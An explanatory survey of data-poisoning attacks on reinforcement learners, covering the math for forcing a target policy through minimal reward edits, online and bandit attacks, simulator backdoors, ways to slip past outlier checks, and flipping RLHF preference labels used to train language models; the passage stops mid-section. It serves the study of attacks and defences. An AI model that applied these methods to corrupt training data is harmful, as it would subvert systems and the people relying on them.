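# Poisoning reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset and in environments the attacker does not know

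## What does it mean to poison a reinforcement learner?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, uses rewards to learn how to act over a series of steps. Engineers have applied it to robots, recommender systems, self-driving cars and finance. A poisoning attack corrupts the data or feedback from which the program learns, so that it learns to act badly or in a way the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers have studied two main settings. In one, the attacker edits a fixed dataset before training starts. In the other, the attacker tampers with the learner's experience during training, and may begin without knowing how the environment behaves. The settings differ largely in what the attacker knows. The first attacker has all the data the learner will use, while the second is at a disadvantage because it has to learn about the environment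 by watching.

### States, actions and values

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each action in each state. Its transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state after a given state and action. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

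In a simple example, a robot vacuum cleaner has two states, full battery and low battery, and two actions, clean and dock. Cleaning on a full battery earns 6 points and leaves the battery low. Cleaning on a low battery is slow, so it earns 1 point, and the battery stays low. Docking earns nothing and leaves the battery full. Nothing is random, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. We set γ to 0.5, so a point earned one step from now counts half and a point two steps away counts a quarter.

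The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward, discounted in this way, from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Under the best policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) use in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big(\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

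Here R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the maximum is the value of the best action in s′. The vacuum cleaner's best policy is to clean when its battery is full and dock when it is low. Cleaning on a full battery is then worth 8 (6 now plus half of 4), and docking on a low battery is worth 4 (0 now plus half of 8). Cleaning on a low battery is worth 3, one point less than docking.

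Now suppose that someone alters the records so that cleaning on a low battery appears to earn 3 points. Cleaning on a low battery forever is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6 points, compared with 4.5 for docking. A learner that reasons correctly from these records will never dock again, even though the attacker changed only one number and left the learning algorithm unchanged. Any false reward above 2 would have had the same effect.

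### Batch and online learning

In batch, or offline, reinforcement learning, the learner learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner that Ma and colleagues attack estimates an MDP from these records and finds the best policy for it.

An online learner produces its own data. It acts, records what happened, updates its policy and acts again. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) point out in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* that an attacker can alter only the current round of data, because the later rounds do not exist yet. Those later rounds will depend on the policy, which depends on the earlier rounds, including any poisoned data. If early tampering leads the vacuum cleaner to stop docking, its records soon cover only slow cleaning on a low battery,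 and an attacker who watches it learns nothing more about what happens when the battery is full.

Short-sighted tampering can also backfire. Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to reduce a learner's total reward and steers it towards the action with the lower immediate reward. But several steps later, that action leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the learner.

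### Neighbouring ideas

Poisoning changes the policy itself, whereas a test-time attack leaves a trained policy as it is and distorts its input. Ma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters some pixels in the video game Pong, which makes the policy move the paddle down instead of up. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a test-time attack that perturbs the observed states to minimise the policy's total reward. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that the effect of a test-time attack disappears when the attack ends, while the effect of poisoning remains in the policy.

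The distinction between poisoning and test-time attacks is less clear for some newer systems, which keep adapting after deployment by using a record of recent steps in their input. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies an attacker who corrupts the rewards in that record. The attack happens at test time but, like poisoning, works by changing what the system learns.

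Reward shaping also alters rewards, but it does so to help the learner learn faster, by giving it extra rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Each state is given a number called its potential, and the extra reward at each step is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's full battery has a potential of 2 and its low battery has a potential of 0. Docking on a low battery now earns 1 point immediately, but within each state the Q-values of both actions shift by the same amount, so their order does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. A poisoner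 who wants to change the best policy must therefore alter the rewards in a way that these two methods cannot.

Backdoors are closer to poisoning, because the attacker plants them during training. A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears. According to *BehaviorGuard* (2026), the trigger may be a single pattern, such as a patch of three by three pixels, or a sequence of actions spread over several steps. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through a malicious simulator that neither reads nor changes any reward. If the agent meets the trigger and does not take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator carries out random actions for a while. Random actions nearly always bring less reward, so the chosen action becomes the better choice. Ordinary poisoning makes the policy go wrong in everyday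 use, without a trigger.

### What the attacker changes, and why

Sun and colleagues illustrate these attacks with a recommender system, where the user is the state, the recommended item is the action and a click is the reward. An attacker might poison rewards by blocking or faking clicks, poison states by raising a teenager's recorded age so that unsuitable items appear, or poison actions by slipping a fake item into the list.

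It also matters where the change happens. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, separate three places:

- In observation poisoning, the attacker modifies the reward or state signal on its way to the learner.
- In environment poisoning, the attacker changes the MDP itself. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied changes both to rewards and to dynamics, and give inventory management as a case where dynamics are the more natural target, since supply and demand drive the state.
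- In action poisoning, the attacker swaps the learner's action for another before it reaches the environment. The learner receives a genuine reward and a genuine next state, and credits them to the wrong action.

Action poisoning is the most restricted of the three, because the attacker can only choose among outcomes that the environment already offers. Falsified next states can mislead the learner even when every reward is intact. If the vacuum cleaner's battery were falsely reported as still low after docking, docking would be worth 1 and cleaning 2. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) considers an attacker who can change both next states and rewards. A newer target is the preference data used to train many language models, in which a person has marked which of two answers is better. *Efficient Preference Poisoning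 Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses an attacker who flips some of those marks.

Attackers try either to make the learner's total reward as low as possible (a non-targeted attack) or to make the learner adopt a target policy, a complete rule of behaviour they have written in advance (a targeted attack). Sun and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge, non-targeted attacks are usually harder, because the attacker must first discover the worst way to behave, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and then lead the learner to behave that way. Most of the theory concerns targeted attacks. It usually requires the target policy to beat its alternatives by some positive margin in the poisoned data, so that the learner cannot choose another policy because of a tie.

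Papers measure attack cost in different ways, so the costs they report are not comparable. Ma and colleagues measure the size of the changes to the recorded rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) average the changes over time when the learner is online, and Liu and Lai count replaced actions.

### Regret

Many results about online attacks rest on an assumption about how well the learner learns. Its regret is the total reward it has missed compared with the best policy. For a learner that runs without interruption, Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) define regret after T steps as

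$$\text{Regret}(T) = \rho^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

where ρ* is the best achievable average reward per step and r_t is the reward received at step t. Liu and Lai's learner starts afresh after a fixed number of steps (an episode), and they instead add up, over the episodes, the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the one in use.

A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grows as the square root of the number of steps, for instance, it reaches 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Several standard algorithms have a mathematical guarantee of this kind.

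An attacker can exploit this guarantee. If the altered feedback makes the target policy the best one by a clear margin, each departure from that policy adds to the learner's regret. Since regret grows slowly, departures must become rare. The attacker only needs to know that the algorithm works well, not how it works. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues remark that the learner's efficiency backfires here.

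### From gold stars to bandits

The mathematics of poisoning was first developed for benign purposes. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, asked how a teacher with a limited supply of gold stars could get a student to study well, or how a shop could use discounts to get a customer to buy. They modelled the student or customer as an agent in an MDP and let the interested party add rewards to states, but not punishments, within a fixed budget. They proved that finding the most valuable behaviour the interested party can induce within that budget is NP-hard, by showing that a solution would also solve the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit.

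Their interested party knew the dynamics but not what the agent wanted, and had to learn this from its behaviour. The party guesses a reward function that fits what the agent has done so far, then offers incentives that would work if the guess were right. If the agent does something else, the guess was wrong, and the response also rules out other guesses. In experiments this took very few rounds, on problems of up to 20 states and 5 actions. A year later Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, fixed the desired policy in advance, which effectively makes it a target policy. The problem also became easier, since a linear program solves it when the agent's rewards are known. Ma and colleagues observe that teaching and attacking are mathematically the same.

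Attacks on online learners started with the multi-armed bandit, a single-state problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, each with an unknown average reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considered an attacker who sees and can alter each reward before it reaches the learner, and who wants the learner to pick an inferior target arm almost always.

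An attacker who knew all the averages would find this easy. Whenever the learner picks another arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that arm's average slightly below the target's. This makes the target the best arm, and a learner whose regret grows with the logarithm of T picks the others only about log T times, so the total amount subtracted is also logarithmic. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to do so in nearly every round, and the total change would grow in proportion to T. Zhang and Parkes's teacher is limited to this second method because it is not allowed to punish the learner.

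Jun and colleagues' attacker does not know the arms' average rewards, so it cannot tell how large a constant to subtract from every other arm's rewards. The constant must exceed the largest gap between another arm's average and the target's. The attacker instead estimates the averages as the attack goes on. Against a learner that mostly picks the arm with the best record and sometimes explores at random (the ε-greedy algorithm), the attacker lowers each non-target reward just enough to keep that arm's running average below the target's by a safety margin, which shrinks as evidence about the target accumulates. If exploration fades at the usual rate, the total change to the rewards again grows roughly logarithmically, and is close to what an attacker who knew the averages would need.

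They also attacked UCB, an algorithm that favours arms whose average might still turn out to be high. An attacker who knows the number of rounds, T, in advance can do even better against UCB, because the total change it must make to the rewards grows only with the square root of log T. So, at least with a single state, knowing the learner can more than make up for not knowing the environment.

### Two kinds of ignorance

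An attacker may not know the environment, the learner's algorithm, or either one. Papers use the labels white-box and black-box for different combinations of these. Sun and colleagues describe a white-box attacker, who can read the learner's parameters, and a black-box attacker, who has to imitate the learner's policy from observed behaviour. Neither knows the environment. Li and colleagues use black-box to mean that the environment is unknown, while Liu and Lai use it to mean that both the environment and the learner are unknown. Yang and colleagues use a clearer term, dynamics-agnostic, for settings where the attacker must learn to attack from interaction. The table sorts the main papers by what the attacker knows at the start.

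| | Knows the learner's algorithm | Does not know the learner's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the environment** | Ma and colleagues (through the dataset) | Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) |
| **Does not know the environment** | Jun and colleagues (bandits); Sun and colleagues, white-box version | Sun and colleagues, black-box version; Rakhsha and colleagues (2021); Liu and Lai; Li and colleagues |

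No attacker in the bottom right-hand cell is completely ignorant. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) assume a sequence of no-regret learners, so that the attacker can study the early ones and attack the rest. Liu and Lai also assume low regret, and exclude the worst possible target policies. Li and colleagues let the attacker know which states can follow each action, though not how often they do.

The top left-hand cell also needs a qualification. Sun and colleagues count Ma and colleagues among those who assume perfect knowledge of the MDP, which overstates what the attack requires. Ma and colleagues' attacker has the dataset and knows how the learner will estimate the environment from it. If the dataset misrepresents the real environment, the learner's estimate contains the same errors, so the attacker can calculate the attack from that estimate without knowing the real environment.

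## How can someone who edits a fixed dataset choose the policy that is learned?

An attacker who holds the whole dataset can calculate which policy any set of altered rewards will produce, and so can look for the smallest alteration that produces the policy they want. Ma and colleagues turned this search into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They applied it to a learner that keeps a table of every state and action, and to one that steers a physical system whose motion follows linear equations.

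### What the learner does and what the attacker knows

The tabular learner estimates an MDP from the records, using observed frequencies as transition probabilities. If the data contain ten records of an action in a state, and seven of them lead to the same next state, the learner gives that next state a probability of 0.7. It estimates the reward by averaging the recorded rewards for that action in that state. The learner then plans as if these estimates were exact, which is known as certainty equivalence.

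The attacker reads the dataset before the learner does and may replace any reward with any number, but it does not change the states, actions or next states. The learner's estimate of the dynamics therefore stays the same, so the attacker can compute it once and treat it as a constant.

The attacker does better to use this estimate than the real dynamics. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's dataset has a single record of docking on a low battery, in which the plug slipped and the battery stayed low. The learner will estimate that docking never charges the battery. Docking on a low battery is then worth 1 and cleaning is worth 2, so the learned policy is already to clean, and an attacker who wants the cleaner never to dock doesn't need to change the data. An attacker who relied on the real dynamics would raise the reward for cleaning from 1 to above 2 unnecessarily. If the aim were to make the cleaner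 dock, the same attacker would wrongly believe that the data needed no change.

### A problem with two levels

Write r⁰ for the list of T original rewards, r for the altered list, and π† for the target policy. Estimates made by the learner carry a hat. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{r,\,\hat R}\ \|r-r^0\|_\alpha$$

subject to

$$\hat R=\mathrm{fit}(r),\qquad \{\pi^\dagger\}=\mathrm{plan}(\hat P,\hat R)$$

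The first line is the attack cost, and α is the order of the norm used to measure the changes. Order 1 sums their absolute sizes, order 2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and infinite order counts only the largest absolute change. The two conditions describe the learner. Its estimate fit(r) is the reward function with the smallest sum of squared errors on the altered rewards, and plan(P̂, R̂) is the set of policies with the highest expected discounted reward in the estimated MDP. The curly brackets around π† mean that the target must be the only best policy. The problem has two levels because the attacker's optimisation problem contains the learner's optimisation problems.

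In this form the problem may have no solution. Any false reward above 2 for cleaning on a low battery stops the vacuum cleaner from docking, but there is no smallest number above 2. A reward of 2.1 is a smaller change to the data than 2.2, 2.01 is smaller still, and at exactly 2 the two actions tie. Ma and colleagues therefore require the target action's Q-value to exceed every other action's by at least a fixed margin ε (epsilon). If the attacker edits only this reward and requires a margin of 0.3, the smallest false reward that works is exactly 2.2. With the margin, the attacker may have to change the data slightly more than it otherwise would.

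The margin also removes the main mathematical difficulty. The Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions, which is not a linear operation. But if the target action must be the best one in every state, the attacker already knows which action attains the maximum, and can write the target action's Q-value in its place. Call that Q-value V(s) in state s, and let x stand for a possible next state. The tabular learner's reward estimate is still an average of the altered rewards, and the other two conditions become

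$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{x}\hat P(x\mid s,a)\,V(x)$$

$$V(s)\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)$$

The unknowns are the altered rewards, the reward estimates and the Q-values. All three conditions are linear in these unknowns because the estimated dynamics are constants. The objective is convex whenever the order of the norm is at least 1. The problem is then convex, so any locally optimal attack is also globally optimal.

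### Why every target policy is within reach

For the tabular learner this problem always has a solution, whatever the target. The proof rests on a one-to-one match between reward functions and tables of Q-values. In one direction, the Bellman equation gives exactly one table of optimal Q-values for each reward function. In the other direction, anyone who starts from a table of Q-values can rearrange the equation to recover the rewards:

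$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{x}P(x\mid s,a)\,V(x)$$

where V(x) is now the highest Q-value in state x. The attacker can therefore write down whatever Q-values it likes and calculate the rewards that produce them. Ma and colleagues give every target action a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of 0. The best Q-value in every state is then ε, so the rewards come out as (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for all others. To make the vacuum cleaner clean in both states with a margin of 1, the attacker would record 0.5 points for cleaning and −0.5 for docking.

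This answer does not depend on the transition probabilities, so an attacker willing to overwrite every reward can force any policy on this learner without knowing the real or estimated dynamics. Knowing the learner's estimate lets the attacker change fewer rewards, because it can see which ones matter.

The most useful result in Ma and colleagues' paper is a method for finding the smallest change to the rewards that makes the learner adopt the attacker's chosen policy. Showing that such a change exists is easier, and the construction takes only a few lines. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS fairly called it "pretty obvious" that full control over the rewards gives full control over the policy.

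### A two-state example by hand

Ma and colleagues' smallest experiment has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns 1 point and moving earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, and the dataset has four records, one for each action in each state. Staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the learner stays. The attacker wants it to move in both states, with a margin of 1, and measures the size of the changes to the dataset with the 2-norm.

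The two states are mirror images, so the cheapest attack treats them alike. Let m be the altered reward for moving and s the altered reward for staying. A learner that always moves collects m at every step, which is worth 10m. Staying once and then moving forever is worth s + 9m. The margin therefore requires

$$10m\ \ge\ s+9m+1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m-s\ \ge\ 1$$

In the original data m − s is −1, and the attacker has to raise it by 2 in each state. Squaring penalises large changes, so the smallest attack splits the change equally, raising m from 0 to 1 and lowering s from 1 to 0, which swaps the two rewards. It changes four records by 1 point each, so its size is √4 = 2. The Q-values also swap, making moving worth 10 and staying worth 9. Ma and colleagues' solver found the same attack.

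Under the norm of order 1, the size of the change to the rewards would be 4, and the attacker could split each difference of 2 between the two rewards in any proportion. The discount factor does not affect the size of the change in this example, because the learner can expect the same future reward from either state.

Ma and colleagues compared this attack with reward shaping, using each state's optimal value, 10, as its potential. Shaping subtracts 1 from every reward, so staying earns 0 and moving earns −1. The change is the same size as the attack's, 1 point in each of four records for a norm of 2, but the learner still learns to stay, and does so sooner. The attack works because it shifts the rewards for staying and moving in opposite directions.

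### How the cost grows

Solving the problem gives the exact cost, but an attacker can estimate it beforehand from the clean data. Let Δ(ε) be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's original Q-value falls short of its best rival plus the margin. If the target action never falls short, Δ(ε) is zero and no attack is necessary. Ma and colleagues proved that the cheapest attack r* satisfies

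$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)n^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \|r^*-r^0\|_\alpha\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}$$

where n is the smallest number of records that any action has in any state. The upper bound comes from one particular attack. The attacker raises the Q-value of every target action by half of Δ(ε), lowers all the others by the same amount, and converts the result back into rewards. No reward then moves by more than (1 + γ)/2 times Δ(ε). The lower bound starts from the state where the target falls furthest short. There, at least one of the two competing Q-values must move by half of Δ(ε), and this is impossible unless some reward estimate moves by at least (1 − γ)/2 times Δ(ε). Since an estimate is an average, the attacker has to shift the records behind it, and the proof shows that shifting them all equally is never more expensive than any other way.

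In the two-state example, Δ(ε) is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. The lower bound is ½ × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.1 and the upper bound is ½ × 1.9 × 2 × √4 = 3.8, while the true cost is 2. The gap between the bounds widens as the learner gives more weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lower bound falls to 0.01 and the upper bound rises to 3.98, but the true cost is still 2.

The upper bound on the attack's cost grows in proportion to the number of records under the norm of order 1, with the square root of that number under order 2, and not at all under infinite order. With more data, the attacker has to change more rewards, but no single change becomes more conspicuous. If the two-state dataset held 100 copies of each record, the attacker would still change each reward by 1 point, but the order-2 cost would be √400 = 20.

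Rakhsha and colleagues found that the problem is also convex and always has a solution when the learner maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted total. They extended Ma and colleagues' proof to obtain a lower bound on the size of the change the attacker must make.

### Two grid worlds

The next two experiments use small mazes. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it hits a wall. The dataset has one record for every action in every cell, the margin is 0.1, and the cost is again the norm of order 2.

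In the first maze, the reward is −1 for entering an ordinary cell, −10 for entering a grey cell, and +2 for reaching the goal. The best route is a long detour around the grey cells, and the attacker wants the agent to take a shorter route through two of them. The attack succeeds with a change to the rewards that has a norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards.

*Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, the lead author's doctoral thesis (Ma, 2021), gives the individual changes. The attacker raises rewards along the target route and lowers them along the original one. The largest reduction, 0.572, is at the start of the detour, and each later one is about a tenth smaller than the one before, down to 0.200. Because of discounting, early rewards count for more in the decision at the starting cell, so a change of the same size has more effect there.

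One change does not fit this pattern. The attacker adds 2.139 to the reward for choosing "up" at the goal, which accounts for about two thirds of the sum of squares used to compute the total cost. In this maze the agent stays at the goal forever, and in the clean data every action there has a reward of zero. After the attack, the agent can choose "up" repeatedly and receive the added reward each time. These rewards are discounted more heavily if the agent arrives later, so it now accepts the two penalties of 10 to reach the goal sooner.

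Under the norm of order 1, the attacker adds 3.27 to that one reward and leaves every other record unchanged. The change has a norm of 3.27, compared with an original norm of 105. With rewards discounted by a tenth at each step, receiving 3.27 at every step forever is worth about 33 points on arrival, which is more than enough to make the short cut worthwhile. The attack relies on the learner planning as if the agent keeps acting after it reaches the goal. If reaching the goal ended the task, there would be no later reward to falsify.

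The second maze has two goals, worth 1 and 2 points, and the agent loses 1 point on every other step. The 2-point goal is too far away to be worth reaching, but the attacker wants the agent to go there. The attacker's change to the rewards has a norm of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. Under the norm of order 1, these figures are 1.05 and 121, and the attacker changes the rewards of 12 of the 124 state-action pairs.

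This maze also gives an idea of how much the attacker gains from knowing the learner's estimate of the dynamics. The blind attack from the feasibility proof would replace nearly every −1 with a number close to zero, at an attack cost of roughly 10. An attacker who knows where each action leads, according to the data, can reduce that cost to 0.38.

The small ratios of reward change to original norm are a poor guide to how large the attacks are. The same NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues pointed out that adding a billion to every reward would leave the policy unchanged but bring the ratio close to zero. The reviewer suggested subtracting the mean reward before taking the norm. In the two-state example, the original rewards then have a norm of 1, and the attack is twice as large. In the second maze, where nearly every reward is −1, subtracting the mean reduces the norm from 11.09 to between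 4 and 5, by a rough calculation from the published totals. This raises the attack's relative size from about 3% to between 8% and 10%. The reviewer also noted that one large change will always look small when divided by the norm of many untouched rewards, and the single edit of 3.27 is such a change.

### Steering a vehicle to the wrong place

Ma and colleagues' second learner is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. States and actions are now lists of numbers, such as positions and forces. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The reward is the negative of a quadratic loss, which typically grows with the squares of the distance from a desired state and of the effort. The learner estimates the dynamics and the loss from the records, then computes the best controller for those estimates.

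With a tabular learner, the attacker can adjust the reward for each action in each state separately. The regulator summarises all the rewards in a few coefficients (18 for a vehicle with four state variables and two forces), and the attacker can influence the policy only through those. The best controller for a quadratic loss is always linear, meaning that the action equals a matrix K times the state, plus a constant k, so the attacker cannot make the regulator learn a policy that is not linear.

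The attacker also cannot induce many linear policies. In the simplest case, the state is one number and the next state is the current state plus the action. For any loss that penalises distance and effort, the best K lies between −1 and 0. The attacker can make the learner correct half of its error at each step (K = −0.5), but no falsified reward will make it overshoot (K = −1.5) or move further away (K = 0.5).

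Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which linear controllers are optimal for some quadratic loss. In *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020) use a convex test to check whether a given controller is one of them. Ma and colleagues avoid the question by having the attacker choose a quadratic loss and target the controller that minimizes it under the learner's estimated dynamics. At least one successful attack then exists, because the attacker can replace every reward with the negative of that loss.

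Fixing the target in advance also simplifies the mathematics, much as it did in the tabular case. One of the conditions for the target matrix K† to be optimal is

$$-\gamma \hat B^{\top} X \hat A=\big(\hat R+\gamma \hat B^{\top}X\hat B\big)K^\dagger$$

where Â and B̂ are the estimated dynamics, R̂ is now the penalty on effort, and X is a matrix that summarises future losses. The unknowns are R̂ and X, and the equation is linear in both because K† is a known constant. Palan and colleagues have to find K as well, so it multiplies the other unknowns, the problem stops being convex, and they fall back on an approximate method.

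The remaining obstacle is that the learner's fitting step is a constrained optimisation problem nested inside the attacker's. The constraints ensure that effort always adds to the loss and distance never reduces it. Ma and colleagues replace this inner problem with a stricter condition, that the best unconstrained fit must also satisfy the constraints. An unconstrained least-squares fit reduces to a set of linear equations, so the attacker's problem becomes convex.

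This stricter version, or surrogate, can miss attacks that would work. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that picks the number a ≥ 0 that minimises (a + 3)², which is 0. The surrogate requires the unconstrained minimum to be non-negative, but that minimum is at −3, so the surrogate has no solution. For the regulator, the attacker's own loss guarantees that the surrogate has a solution, but that solution may require a larger change to the data than the smallest attack that works.

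In the experiment, a vehicle of mass 1 moves on a plane with some friction. It starts at position (1, 1), and minimizing the true loss moves it to the origin. The learner receives 400 records of the vehicle moving under random forces. The attacker wants the vehicle to stop near (0, 1) instead.

The learner's estimates from these records are slightly wrong, so the policy it learns without the attack differs a little from the true optimum. The attacker computes the target policy from the same estimates, and the policy learned from the poisoned data matches it in every digit that Ma and colleagues report. The attack barely changes the matrix K. Nearly all of the change is in the constant k, which goes from about (0, 0) to (−0.01, 1.35). The vehicle responds to its position and speed almost exactly as before, but a constant extra push changes where it comes to rest.

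The attacker's changes to the rewards have a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. The typical change is about 0.04, and the typical size of a reward is about 5.6. Under the norm of order 1, the attacker changes only 10 of the 400 rewards, and the norm of the changes is 5.44, compared with 2,088.57 for the original rewards.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

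The strongest assumption is that the attacker can edit rewards freely. MPI-SWS's *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial co-presented by two of Ma's co-authors, states that any target policy is feasible if the attacker can change rewards without limit and if rewards depend on the action as well as the state. The goal of the first maze shows why the second condition is needed. All four actions there lead back to the same cell, so if the reward depended only on the cell, no change to the rewards could make "up" better than "left".

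The tutorial adds that some targets become infeasible when rewards must lie between 0 and 1. This can happen only when the attacker needs a margin larger than 1, because a reward of 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action gives the target a margin of exactly 1 in any environment.

A limit on the size of each change hinders the attacker more. In the two-state example, an attacker who may change each reward by at most d can raise m − s from −1 to at most 2d − 1. The attacker therefore needs a d of at least 1 to reach a margin of 1, and a d above 0.5 to make moving the only best choice.

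Learners that generalise across states also limit the attacker, as in the regulator example. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies online learners in environments where both rewards and dynamics are linear in a set of features. It gives a convex test of whether an attacker can induce a given target policy with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. Some combinations of environment and target fail the test, even when the learner has no special defences. A tabular learner is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, so the result that every target is feasible depends largely on the learner being tabular.

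Ma and colleagues also need at least one record of every action in every state, since otherwise the tabular learner has no estimate for the missing actions. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the same assumption for datasets that several learners share, and prove that without it the attacker cannot control some learners. The attacker can edit only records that exist. If an action is missing from the data, a learner may assume that it gives the highest possible reward, and in a single-step problem with bounded rewards, no edit to the other records can make another action look better.

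Knowing the learner's exact algorithm is less important. *Policy Poisoning* covers only two learners, and *COPA* (2022) still described poisoning offline data without knowing the algorithm as an open problem. Wu and colleagues solved a version of it for tabular learners. Their attacker assumes only that the learners' policies solve some game that is plausible given the data, and that no learner picks an action when another would be better whatever the other learners do. The attacker changes the data so that the target action's lowest plausible value exceeds the highest plausible value of every alternative. This requires larger changes than attacking a known learner, but the range of plausible values typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so the extra change needed per record falls as the dataset grows. The attacker can still find the changes with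 a linear program.

How much an attacker must edit the data can depend on what each learner sees. Wu and colleagues give an example with two players who each choose action 1 or 2. A player who chooses action 1 earns 3 or 1 points, depending on the other player's choice, and a player who chooses action 2 earns 2 or 0. Action 1 earns one point more whatever the other player does, so an attacker who wants both players to choose it doesn't need to change anything. But if each player saw only its own actions and rewards, and the data happened to contain mostly rewards of 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, action 2 would look better, and the attacker would have to edit the data to make action 1 look better.

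Only some attackers could plausibly have full access to the data. Ma's thesis mentions groups of users who post fake film ratings and insiders who alter existing feedback. The insiders resemble the attacker in the model. The users control only their own ratings and cannot read everyone else's first, so they could not compute the smallest effective change to the data in this way.

The thesis also warns that large changes may trigger an outlier detector and that frequent changes may attract attention. The choice of norm trades one risk against the other, since order 1 concentrates the changes in a few records and order 2 spreads them out. In the first maze, a simple check for unusually high rewards would catch both attacks, because no genuine reward exceeds 2 points and the poisoned reward at the goal is 2.139 in one attack and 3.27 in the other. The attacker could avoid this by adding an upper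 limit on rewards, which would keep the optimization problem convex but might require larger changes overall. A later section covers *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which builds a more principled defence on nearly the same model of the attacker.

The environments are tiny. Another NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments underwhelming and asked whether the optimisation could handle larger problems. An optimal attack can shift all the records of one action in one state by the same amount, so the attacker has to solve for only one change per state-action pair, however many records there are. Larger problems are hard because the method needs a table of all the states, and nobody can list every state of a robot that sees through a camera.

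The NeurIPS committee also sought an outside opinion on the paper by Ma and colleagues. The reviewer called the results "far from real applications" because they cover only offline learning with simple algorithms, and asked for a better case that the scenario is realistic. Later researchers have worked on the first criticism. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies offline learners that use neural networks rather than tables.

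## Does dataset poisoning work on deep offline learners and on preference data?

Attacks on deep offline learners succeed in simulation, but the attacker cannot use the exact calculation that works on tabular learners. Most of these attacks try to lower the learner's total reward rather than impose a target policy. With human preference data, the attacker regains some of that exactness, because flipping one label has a simple, predictable effect on certain models.

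### Why the convex method fails on neural networks

Ma and colleagues' convex method relies on linear conditions that hold for a tabular learner. A deep learner instead stores its Q-values or policy in the weights of a neural network. The Q-values are a non-linear function of those weights, which result from a long training run, so no set of linear conditions describes which policy the altered rewards will produce.

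Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how well a new policy would perform. A hospital might rely on such an estimate before adopting a treatment policy, so a poisoner could get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected. The attacker may alter only a small share of the records and must choose which. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 records out of 1,000, and to try them all the attacker would have to refit the evaluator's model for each one.

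Lobo and colleagues replaced the exact problem with an approximation:

$$\text{change in the estimate}\ \approx\ \sum_i I_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

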